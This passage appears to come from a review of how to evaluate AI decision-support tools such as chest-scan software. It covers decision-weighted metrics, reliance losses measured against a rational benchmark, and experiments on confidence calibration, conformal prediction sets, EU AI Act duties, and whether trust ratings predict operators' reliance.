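### Stating the weights openly

Schneider and colleagues propose a prior-weighted utility metric, which is the average loss under weights that evaluators choose themselves. For yes/no decisions they use a lopsided bell curve that peaks at *c* = 0.1. Nine-tenths of its weight lies where a miss is between about 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. If the same weights apply to the decision whether to check a scan, Tool A scores 0.105, Tool B 0.061 and the corrected Tool B 0.049, where lower is better. Their Brier scores, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.12, put the tools in the same order but closer together.

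To test the idea, they trained ten classification models on each of five public data sets and ranked them by each metric. They then ranked the same models by the cost of the decisions made with them, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.8 means that nine pairs in ten agree. The median values over 100 repeats were:

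| Data set | ECE | AUROC for errors | Brier score | Log loss | Prior-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.61 | −0.38 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The new metric ranked first on every data set, but the test favoured it because the researchers drew the decision costs from the same curve that supplies its weights. Its lead over log loss was only 0.07 to 0.15. ECE was much further behind, and the AUROC for errors varied from 0.76 to −0.38. So a buyer who switched from ECE to the Brier score or log loss would get much of the improvement without choosing weights.

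Three case studies used costs from outside this set-up. The new metric for yes/no decisions agreed best with the profits from approving credit, even though the costs in one of the two data sets differed sharply from the assumed ones. In peer-to-peer lending, the metric designed for picking a few cases came second. In the third study, a wind farm operator had to decide how much electricity to offer a day ahead. The new metrics agreed best with the operator's earnings, but τ was only 0.16, and the ranges across resampled days extended from below zero to about 0.4. This is weak support for the claim that the new metrics reliably track real payoffs.

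All these comparisons judge decisions by their average result, but some operators want a guarantee instead. Simeone considers an operator who cares about the result she can count on with, say, 95% probability. She needs only a set of diagnoses that contains the true one at least 95% of the time, and she should choose the treatment whose worst result across that set is best. If the set is well chosen, she does as well by her own standard as she would with the probability of every diagnosis. A metric based on average results could easily mislead her about which tool to buy.

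### Comparing operators with a rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how far real operators fall short of the ideal operator that Schneider and colleagues assume, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin with a contradiction in the usual idea of appropriate reliance. When a person advised by an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. But researchers often find that most of her mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition treats as relying on it too much.

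Their solution is to compare the operator with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the same advice and her first answer, and who knows how often she and the tool are each right in similar cases. In the 100-case example, the operator was right in 70 cases by herself, the tool was right in 80, and they disagreed in 30. Suppose 18 of those disagreements were over X-rays taken standing up, where the tool was right 16 times, and 12 were over X-rays taken in bed, where she was right 8 times.

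| Decision-maker | How the disagreements are settled | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the better source overall, which is the tool | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the tool on standing X-rays and the operator on the others | 84 |
| Benchmark at the operator's rate | Follow the tool 21 times, as she did, but in the best 21 cases | 83 |
| The operator | Follow the tool in 15 of the 20 cases where it was right and 6 of the 10 where it was wrong | 79 |

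Combining the two sources could add at most 4 cases, the distance from the baseline to the benchmark. Guo and colleagues use this distance as the unit for two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and is (84 − 83)/4 = 0.25 here. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, and is (83 − 79)/4 = 1. Her relative self-reliance of 0.40 suggested that she should resist the tool more, but following it less often would gain her at most one case, while learning that it does poorly on X-rays taken in bed could gain her four.

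Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better than they were. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by combining their own judgment with the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from doing so.

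The third asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, both as a probability and as a yes or no. No fixed rule connected their probabilities to their yes/no answers. This is a problem for any evaluation that assumes operators apply a threshold, including the calculations for Tools A and B.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the rational decision-maker learn from the experiment's own answers, so it came close to knowing who was right in each case. This overstates what any person could have achieved, and probably overstates the discrimination loss too. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which lowers the estimated benchmark, and report reaching the same conclusions.

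### Do people and AI decide better together?

If only decisions count, we first need to know whether they improve when a person is added to a tool, or a tool to a person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and pooled results from 74 of them, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people, the AI and the two together performed. This gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

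| Comparison | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI advice clearly helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), the kind that interpretive tools support. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to follow it. In one experiment, people sorted bird photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people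 scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference to the results. This casts doubt on the idea that a confidence display improves decisions by itself. The analysis can't show whether calibration helps, because it recorded only whether the AI's confidence was shown, not whether it was accurate. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because choosing the better performer after the results are in favours whichever one did well by chance.

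Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost all from studies that the first analysis did not include. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. This time, gains over people alone were larger in studies that used explanations and in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues regard these patterns as ideas for new experiments, since studies that used explanations may also have differed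 in other ways.

One possible reason for the losses is that participants had no chance to get better at using the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this argument in response to the first meta-analysis and calls for experiments that test how people learn to work with AI. A volunteer probably doesn't learn in half an hour which of a tool's readings to doubt, though a radiologist who has used it for a year may know.

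### Unknown costs and slow trials

Critics reply that evaluators seldom know how bad an error would be. A security team can price an analyst's time but not a breach that hasn't happened, and a patient and her physician may disagree about how bad an unnecessary scan is. Schneider and colleagues concede that choosing the weights is "neither straightforward nor unique" and that a maker could pick weights that favour its own product. They recommend publishing the weights, reporting several versions and checking whether changing the weights alters the ranking. In their own tests, the metric for yes/no decisions remained among the best even when the typical decision changed from one where a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse.

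The objection is weakened by the fact that a buyer who uses accuracy or the Brier score also relies on weights, usually without knowing what they are. A decision curve also helps, because it shows the result at each threshold. Neither point settles disputes about what counts as harm, such as whether a chest-scan tool should be penalised for finding small air pockets that would have healed without treatment.

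The second reply is that observing real outcomes takes time, because it requires a trial and serious errors are rare. Suppose a tool would cut missed pneumothoraces from 2% of patients to 1%. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if physicians varied in how they used the tool. The maker might well update the software before the trial ended. Few such trials exist. Most of the experiments behind the two meta-analyses measured performance on set tasks and provided no evidence on long-term effects such as the loss of skills.

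Evaluators will therefore need substitutes for outcomes. Net benefit and prior-weighted metrics are as quick to compute from archived cases as ECE, and for yes/no decisions they are better substitutes. But evaluators still need to test with the tool's users whether the predicted gains occur.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates both the tool and the operator's role, but it leaves the choice of metric open. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions the accuracy level and the metrics they used. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

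Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the accuracy users can expect, what could change it, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14, which covers automation bias and the power to override, requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

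None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or for how many errors human overseers must catch. The makers of Tools A and B could both declare 80% accuracy, and a hospital reading only that figure would not learn that one tool can cost twice as much to use as the other.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include chest-scan software.

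## Do people decide better when the stated confidence is calibrated?

The cost calculations for Tools A and B assumed a physician who treats the displayed number as a probability and compares it with her threshold. Real people may ignore the number, misread it, or have information about the case that the tool lacks, so experiments are needed to find out whether calibration improves their decisions.

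A clean test would give several groups the same readings, ranked the same way by confidence, and vary only the level of stated confidence between groups. Most experiments also changed something else, such as whether people saw any confidence at all.

### Raising and lowering a tool's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closest to running this test. They asked 126 people to decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated tool's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The tool was right on 70% of the photos for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photos, each person judged 30 more without learning the correct answers.

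A second experiment, with another 126 people, added a warning before practice about whether the tool was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also got feedback on each practice photo and learned the tool's accuracy at the end of practice.

| | Average confidence 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a warning** | | | |
| Noticed the mismatch | 29% | – | 26% |
| Switched to the tool's answer when it was right | 17% | 27% | 27% |
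| Switched to the tool's answer when it was wrong | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **With a warning** | | | |
| Noticed the mismatch | 76% | – | 74% |
| Switched to the tool's answer when it was right | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Switched to the tool's answer when it was wrong | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The switching rates look low because they include photos on which the participant already agreed with the tool and had nothing to switch.

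People lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the tool when its stated confidence was ten points too high or too low. All three tools were equally accurate, so accuracy alone could not have predicted this difference. People with the 70% display were right on roughly 77% of photos, better than the tool alone, so they must have been adding knowledge of their own.

Warning people that the tool's confidence was miscalibrated helped them notice the problem but did not significantly improve their results. People warned about overconfidence followed fewer of the tool's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. People told that their tool was underconfident should have followed it more, but they hardly did. They seem to have taken miscalibrated confidence as a sign of a bad tool, since they also rated its predictions as less trustworthy even though its accuracy had not changed.

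Without a warning, the 80% group accepted many more wrong answers but no more right ones. This is puzzling, because if overstated confidence simply made people readier to accept answers, they should have accepted more of both. Individual confidence scores varied by up to 15 points around each average, and the paper does not explain how this variation related to whether the tool was right. The groups may therefore have differed in how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as well as in average confidence. The variation also means that the 70% tool was calibrated only on average, which is a weaker condition than an ECE of zero.

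### Showing confidence to people who know less than the tool

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether seeing a model's confidence helps people. Their 72 participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 40 more, earning 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. Half of them saw the model's confidence, written as "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers checked that these figures matched the model's actual accuracy, so all the confidence shown was calibrated.

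People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who did not see it switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. The pattern also held for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over before seeing the model's prediction. But people who saw the confidence were no more accurate in their final answers than people who did not.

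Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and model errors. Participants alone were right on 65% of the cases and the model on 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. A person should be able to fall back on her own judgment when the model's confidence is low, but here her judgment was no better than the model's on those cases. When the model's confidence was high, she usually agreed with it already. The experiment therefore left little room for confidence scores to improve decisions. It also can't measure the effect of calibration, because no participant saw a miscalibrated display.

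A follow-up replaced the stated confidence with a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped people would trust a prediction less when no single fact stood out, but they found no sign of this, and accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

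Even a calibrated number may mislead someone who doesn't perceive it accurately. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ,

where γ is 1 for someone who perceives probabilities accurately and lower for someone who distorts them. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%.

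In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used this formula in reverse. If the true chance is 79%, their corrected display shows about 90%, so that it feels like 79%. They tested this on two tasks, and participants in both learned the real outcome after each of 20 cases. In one task, 150 people saw forecasts from a neural network trained on Australian weather records and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating.

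Ordinary calibration cut the network's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 in the rain task and from 0.064 to 0.006 in the loan task, but people's ratings followed the calibrated numbers no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. The correlation between ratings and predictions rose significantly only when the researchers added the correction for perception. On the loan task, combining calibration with this correction was not significantly better than using the correction alone.

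The result is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems, because a correlation is poorly suited to detecting calibration's benefits. The calibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two predictions. Someone who gives higher ratings to higher numbers will therefore have a similar correlation before and after, even if calibration moves some of the numbers across the point where she should cancel. A high correlation also doesn't mean good decisions, since someone who faithfully followed a bad forecast would have one too.

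The corrected display could also raise the correlation by spreading the numbers out, which makes them easier to tell apart on a five-point scale. Nizri and colleagues included a control group that saw similarly spread numbers followed by random outcomes, and their correlation was significantly lower. So spread alone does not produce the full effect, though it may explain part of the advantage over ordinary calibration. The experiment does show that a large fall in ECE can leave people's behaviour almost unchanged.

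### When "calibrated" means right and confident

Fregosi and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated tool then offered its answer with high, medium or low confidence, and participants could revise theirs. The tool was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about a quarter. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the tool's confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones.

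The researchers called a case calibrated if the tool was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which was true of eight puzzles. They called it miscalibrated if the tool was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, which was true of seven. The other five had medium confidence. These labels apply to single cases, whereas ECE measures calibration across many readings. Tool A has an ECE of zero, yet if its constant 80% counts as high confidence, each of its 20 errors would be miscalibrated by the researchers' definition.

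The two groups of puzzles differ in whether the tool was more confident when it was right, which is at least as much a matter of discrimination as of calibration. Anyone who follows confident answers and ignores unconfident ones will gain on the first group and be misled on the second. The experiment shows that many people do this. It does not compare a calibrated tool with a miscalibrated one, because every participant used the same tool and saw both kinds of puzzle.

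The two groups also consisted of different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap may come from differences in the puzzles' difficulty. Participants were least likely to be drawn into a wrong answer when the tool's confidence was medium, with an automation bias of 0.07 compared with 0.14 at low confidence. This hints that difficulty played a part, because if confidence alone had driven their choices, they should have followed the tool least when its confidence was low.

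### When overstated confidence helps

Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2022. According to Nizri and colleagues, the study found that making an AI appear more confident than it was improved both the accuracy of people's final decisions and their confidence in those decisions on several tasks. Fregosi and colleagues accept that this can happen in simple settings but warn that the same distortion could make people follow wrong advice when the stakes are high.

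The result makes sense if people give too much weight to their own first answers, as they did in the pooled data of Berger and colleagues. In the earlier example of 100 yes/no questions, this led to about four fewer right answers. A display that exaggerated the tool's confidence could push people to accept more advice and get some of those answers right, without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

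Overstating confidence does harm when people already accept enough advice. In the city-photo experiment, the tool was only slightly more accurate than the people using it. When its confidence was calibrated on average, people switched to its answer in 57% of disagreements. Raising its stated confidence to 80% increased switching to 70% and reduced the benefit of its advice. Both findings can be true because overstatement helps by correcting under-reliance. A tool's maker therefore needs to know that operators under-rely on it before overstating its confidence.

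Exaggerating the stated confidence is also a fragile remedy, because an operator who discovers the exaggeration may start to discount the tool altogether, as people warned about overconfidence did. A physician who needs the number to weigh a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary scan would also be using a false one.

### Confidence that fits the operator's own

In 2023, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez considered people who combine a tool's confidence with their own opinion sensibly, so that neither a higher score from the tool nor a stronger suspicion of their own makes them less likely to act. They proved that, for some perfectly calibrated tools, such people cannot make the best possible decisions, because the best rule would require them to act on a low score and refrain on a higher one.

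Suppose a physician examines 200 patients and then sees a score of 40% or 60% for pneumothorax.

| | Tool displays 40% | Tool displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| She suspects a pneumothorax | 35 of 50 have it (70%) | 30 of 50 have it (60%) |
| She does not | 5 of 50 have it (10%) | 30 of 50 have it (60%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 have it | 60 of 100 have it |

The bottom row shows that the tool is calibrated, but her suspicion is informative only when the score is 40%. This could happen if many of the higher scores came from skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung and would mislead both her and the tool.

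Now suppose that treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of a pneumothorax is above 65%. She should then treat only the patients she suspects whose score is 40%. But under a sensible rule, if she treats them, she must also treat those she suspects whose score is 60%. Treating the first group adds the equivalent of 7.1 correct treatments to the net benefit, and treating the second subtracts the same amount, so no sensible rule does better than treating no one.

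Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem disappears if the tool's confidence is aligned with the operator's own. This means that if one patient has a higher score than another, and the operator suspects disease at least as strongly in the first, then the first is at least as likely to have it. A maker can achieve this, at least approximately, by calibrating the tool separately for each level of the operator's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the tool would display 70% and 60% for the patients she suspects, and 10% and 60% for the others. She could then apply her 65% threshold directly.

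They later tested the theory with 703 people who played an online card game with help from an AI. The researchers could adjust how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own. Players did better when the alignment was closer, and recalibrating the AI's confidence against the players' improved both the alignment and the results.

This is good evidence that the effect exists outside the mathematics, though a card game lets researchers control exactly what each side knows. To measure human-aligned calibration, a hospital would have to record physicians' opinions before they saw the tool's score, for many patients with confirmed diagnoses. The result could also differ between a trainee and a specialist. No maker can certify this kind of calibration from archived scans alone, because it depends on both the tool and its user.

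### Sets of answers instead of a percentage

A tool can also express uncertainty by listing every answer it can't rule out. *Conformal prediction* builds these lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The maker of a tool that gives a probability for each diagnosis could achieve a 95% rate as follows.

1. Take 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each scan, note the probability the tool gave to the true diagnosis.
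3. Sort these 99 probabilities and take the fifth lowest as the cut-off.
4. For a new scan, list every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

If new patients resemble the 99, the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the tool's probabilities aren't calibrated, though poor probabilities make the lists longer.

In a preregistered randomised trial in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee. People made more accurate decisions with the conformal lists. These are short when the tool's confidence is high and long when it is low, while fixed-length lists stay the same length however hard the case is. Because both kinds of list had the same guarantee, the advantage must come from what the conformal lists conveyed about each case.

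Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose, a tool could include the true diagnosis in its list for all of them but for only 75% of the rest, and still reach 95% overall. A physician with a hard case would then have a one-in-four chance of getting a list without the right diagnosis.

### Learning what the number is worth

People who use a tool for months may learn to correct its confidence themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. The colours were equally numerous, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned immediately whether they had judged correctly.

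The AI was right half of the time in all four groups, but its stated confidence differed. It was roughly calibrated in one group, too high in another, too low in a third and reversed in the fourth, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
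| Backwards | 42% | 69% |

People whose tool stated too much or too little confidence eventually did as well as the standard group. When the confidence signal was backward, 44% of people failed to exceed 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two quantities:

log odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log odds of stated confidence,

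where the log odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The intercept *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she responds to its confidence. In their model, she adjusts both after each trial, in proportion to how much the outcome surprised her. At the start, participants treated a stated 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%. Their general trust changed more after the AI's errors than after its successes.

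This seems to conflict with the city-photo experiment, where a warning and ten practice cases did not help. But the overconfident group in the dots experiment had averaged only 55% after ten trials, so ten cases with feedback may be too few. The dots also gave an unusually clear signal. Someone who had fully learned the pattern could judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, while the brain-tumour tool's three diagnostic predictions had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. A physician might also wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, or never find out.

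The participants also had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's. The experiment supports only the claim that people can correct a steady bias in a tool's confidence if that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well and feedback is quick. If an update changed the bias, they would presumably have to learn to correct it again.

### Showing uncertainty in finer detail

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others, and a single percentage hides these differences. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a model, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and one saw the uncertain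 words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

No uncertainty display made people significantly more accurate. They were right 66% of the time without one and between 62% and 65% of the time with one. Shading words did raise agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but the increase was about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong. People became more inclined to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the extra agreement did not make people more accurate.

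People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They seem to have used the diagram instead of checking other sources, which is worrying if its scores are poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers by the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident.

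The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word shading came from the model's internal probabilities, while the other two displays used scores the model gave itself, and all three looked different. The researchers argue that real products differ in just these ways. That is reasonable for someone choosing between products, but the comparison can't show whether the detail, the source of the scores or the graphics caused the effects.

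### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the conflict comes from treating two changes to a tool's confidence as one. Recalibrating a tool usually raises or lowers its confidence but leaves the readings ranked by confidence in nearly the same order, so people follow the tool more or less often. Whether this helps depends on whether they were following it too little or too much before, and on whether they know anything that the tool doesn't. The second change makes confidence better at picking out errors, which affects which readings people follow.

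Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, provide evidence on both changes. They studied an AI that places puzzle pieces following instructions from a person who can't see the board. The probabilities behind its moves were overconfident, averaging 97% when only 53% of the moves were right. Rescaling them cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16 but made them no more useful for identifying which moves to question, as the AUROC for telling right moves from wrong ones went from 0.64 to 0.62.

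The researchers then asked 210 people to judge recorded moves and say whether they would accept each one. Some saw only the AI's original message. Others also saw a description of the piece it had placed, and two of those groups saw expressions of doubt on some moves as well. One group saw doubt on about half of the moves the researchers knew to be wrong, and the other saw it on moves where the AI's uncertainty was high.

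| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% |
| With a description and doubts on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description and doubts from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

Doubts placed by researchers who knew the answers lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points beyond the description's effect, and of right moves by only 5. Doubts placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at finding errors, lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. People responded to the wording in both cases, so whether it helped depended on how well the doubts were placed. No real tool could place them as well as the researchers did, but the comparison shows how much there is to gain from tools that are better at telling right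 moves from wrong ones.

Calibration still matters. The city-photo experiment remains the most direct test of the level of stated confidence, and people lost a large part of the tool's benefit when that level was off by ten points. But the experiment used a single task, online volunteers and a simulated tool, and its groups may have differed in more than calibration. None of these experiments measured the calibration of several real tools and then checked whether the scores predicted how safely people used them. A low ECE gives a buyer reason to expect that operators who take the stated confidence at face value won't be systematically misled. To expect better decisions as well, the buyer would need to know how reliably the tool gives its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, and what the operators can add.

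## Do trust ratings predict what operators do?

To predict how its physicians will use a chest-scan tool, a hospital could ask them how much they trust it. Their answers would help only if physicians who report more trust also follow the tool more. Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance, especially when people can't fully understand the automation, but they did not quantify the link.

### The correlation across people

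*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed 14 articles that measured people's trust in an automated system with a questionnaire and also recorded how they used it. The average correlation between trust and reliance was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. With a correlation that size, if you picked two people at random, the one who reported more trust would also rely on the system more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

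Patton lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and behaviour, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Their average is about 0.15, or 0.16 if larger studies count for more. The highest comes from an experiment with six people, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. One study gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, which may have raised the average a little. Random error in the questionnaires and the records of behaviour would have lowered it. Even if this error had halved the true correlation, that correlation would be only about 0.3, and trust would account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour.

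Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low correlation between the two across people. They then looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised how much people relied on the automation. Average ratings can therefore show which way behaviour will change when a tool improves, but they overstate the size of the change.

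Some studies find no relation between trust ratings and what operators do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 military aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once, with an automated system available to take over. Aviators who tended to trust automation in general also rated this system as more trustworthy, but neither measure of trust predicted how they used it. This is weak evidence, because with 17 people the study had an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it was about 0.63 or stronger.

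### Why trust and behaviour come apart

Operators compare the tool's performance with their own. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in their own performance. Suppose one physician thinks the tool is right 80% of the time and that she is right 90% of the time, while a colleague puts the figures at 70% and 55%. The colleague trusts the tool less but has more reason to follow it. A questionnaire that measures only trust in the tool would wrongly predict that the first physician relies on it more.

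Workload probably matters too, since a busy operator may have no time to do anything but follow the tool. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators accepted more of the system's prompts when their workload was higher. The three workload studies in Patton's review had mixed results. In one, people with a heavier workload trusted the automation more and followed more of its alerts. In another, their trust stayed the same but they looked at the automated task less. In the third, they trusted the automation less but still looked at the task less.

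*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes an experiment in which higher risk lowered people's stated trust in AI advice, relative to human advice, more than it changed their reliance. An operator who feels uneasy about a tool may still rely on it because they have no better source of advice.

There is less evidence on accountability. A physician who would have to answer for a missed pneumothorax might recheck every reading from a tool she trusts. She might also follow a tool she distrusts, because an override that turned out badly would be hard to justify. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated advisor who sometimes overlooked an invalid choice. Participants trusted the advisor less after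 such an error, but they did not trust the AI more when it caught the mistake. This suggests that people hold the human expert responsible even when an AI shapes the result, so operators have some reason to expect blame. But the participants did not operate the tool themselves, and the researchers recorded ratings and intentions rather than reliance.

The last reason is that most questionnaires cover the tool in general, whereas operators decide case by case. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) warns that a rating scale reduces trust to a single value and may miss its context and how it changes over time. Many decisions also don't depend on trust. In the earlier example of 100 yes/no questions, the operator and the tool agreed on 70 from the start, so her trust could affect her final answer in only the other 30.

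### Which performance figures move trust

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested which facts about a model change people's trust in it, and whether those facts also change people's behaviour. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, people gave an answer, saw a model's prediction with its confidence, and answered again.

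The researchers varied three figures between groups. They told people that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60% or 90%. The model's confidence stayed between 50% and 80% for some groups and between 80% and 100% for others. After 20 cases, people learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them. In the last 20 cases, every group saw the same predictions, and 80% of them were right. The table gives the effect of raising each figure on people's responses to those last cases, in standard deviations.

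| Figure raised | Belief that each prediction was right | Switching to the model's answer | Overall trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching and on the overall trust rating, although it was based on only the first 20 cases. Stated accuracy clearly affected trust ratings before people learned how the model had done. Afterwards, its effect on the ratings was small enough to be due to chance, and higher stated accuracy increased trust and switching only when the model had also done well on those cases.

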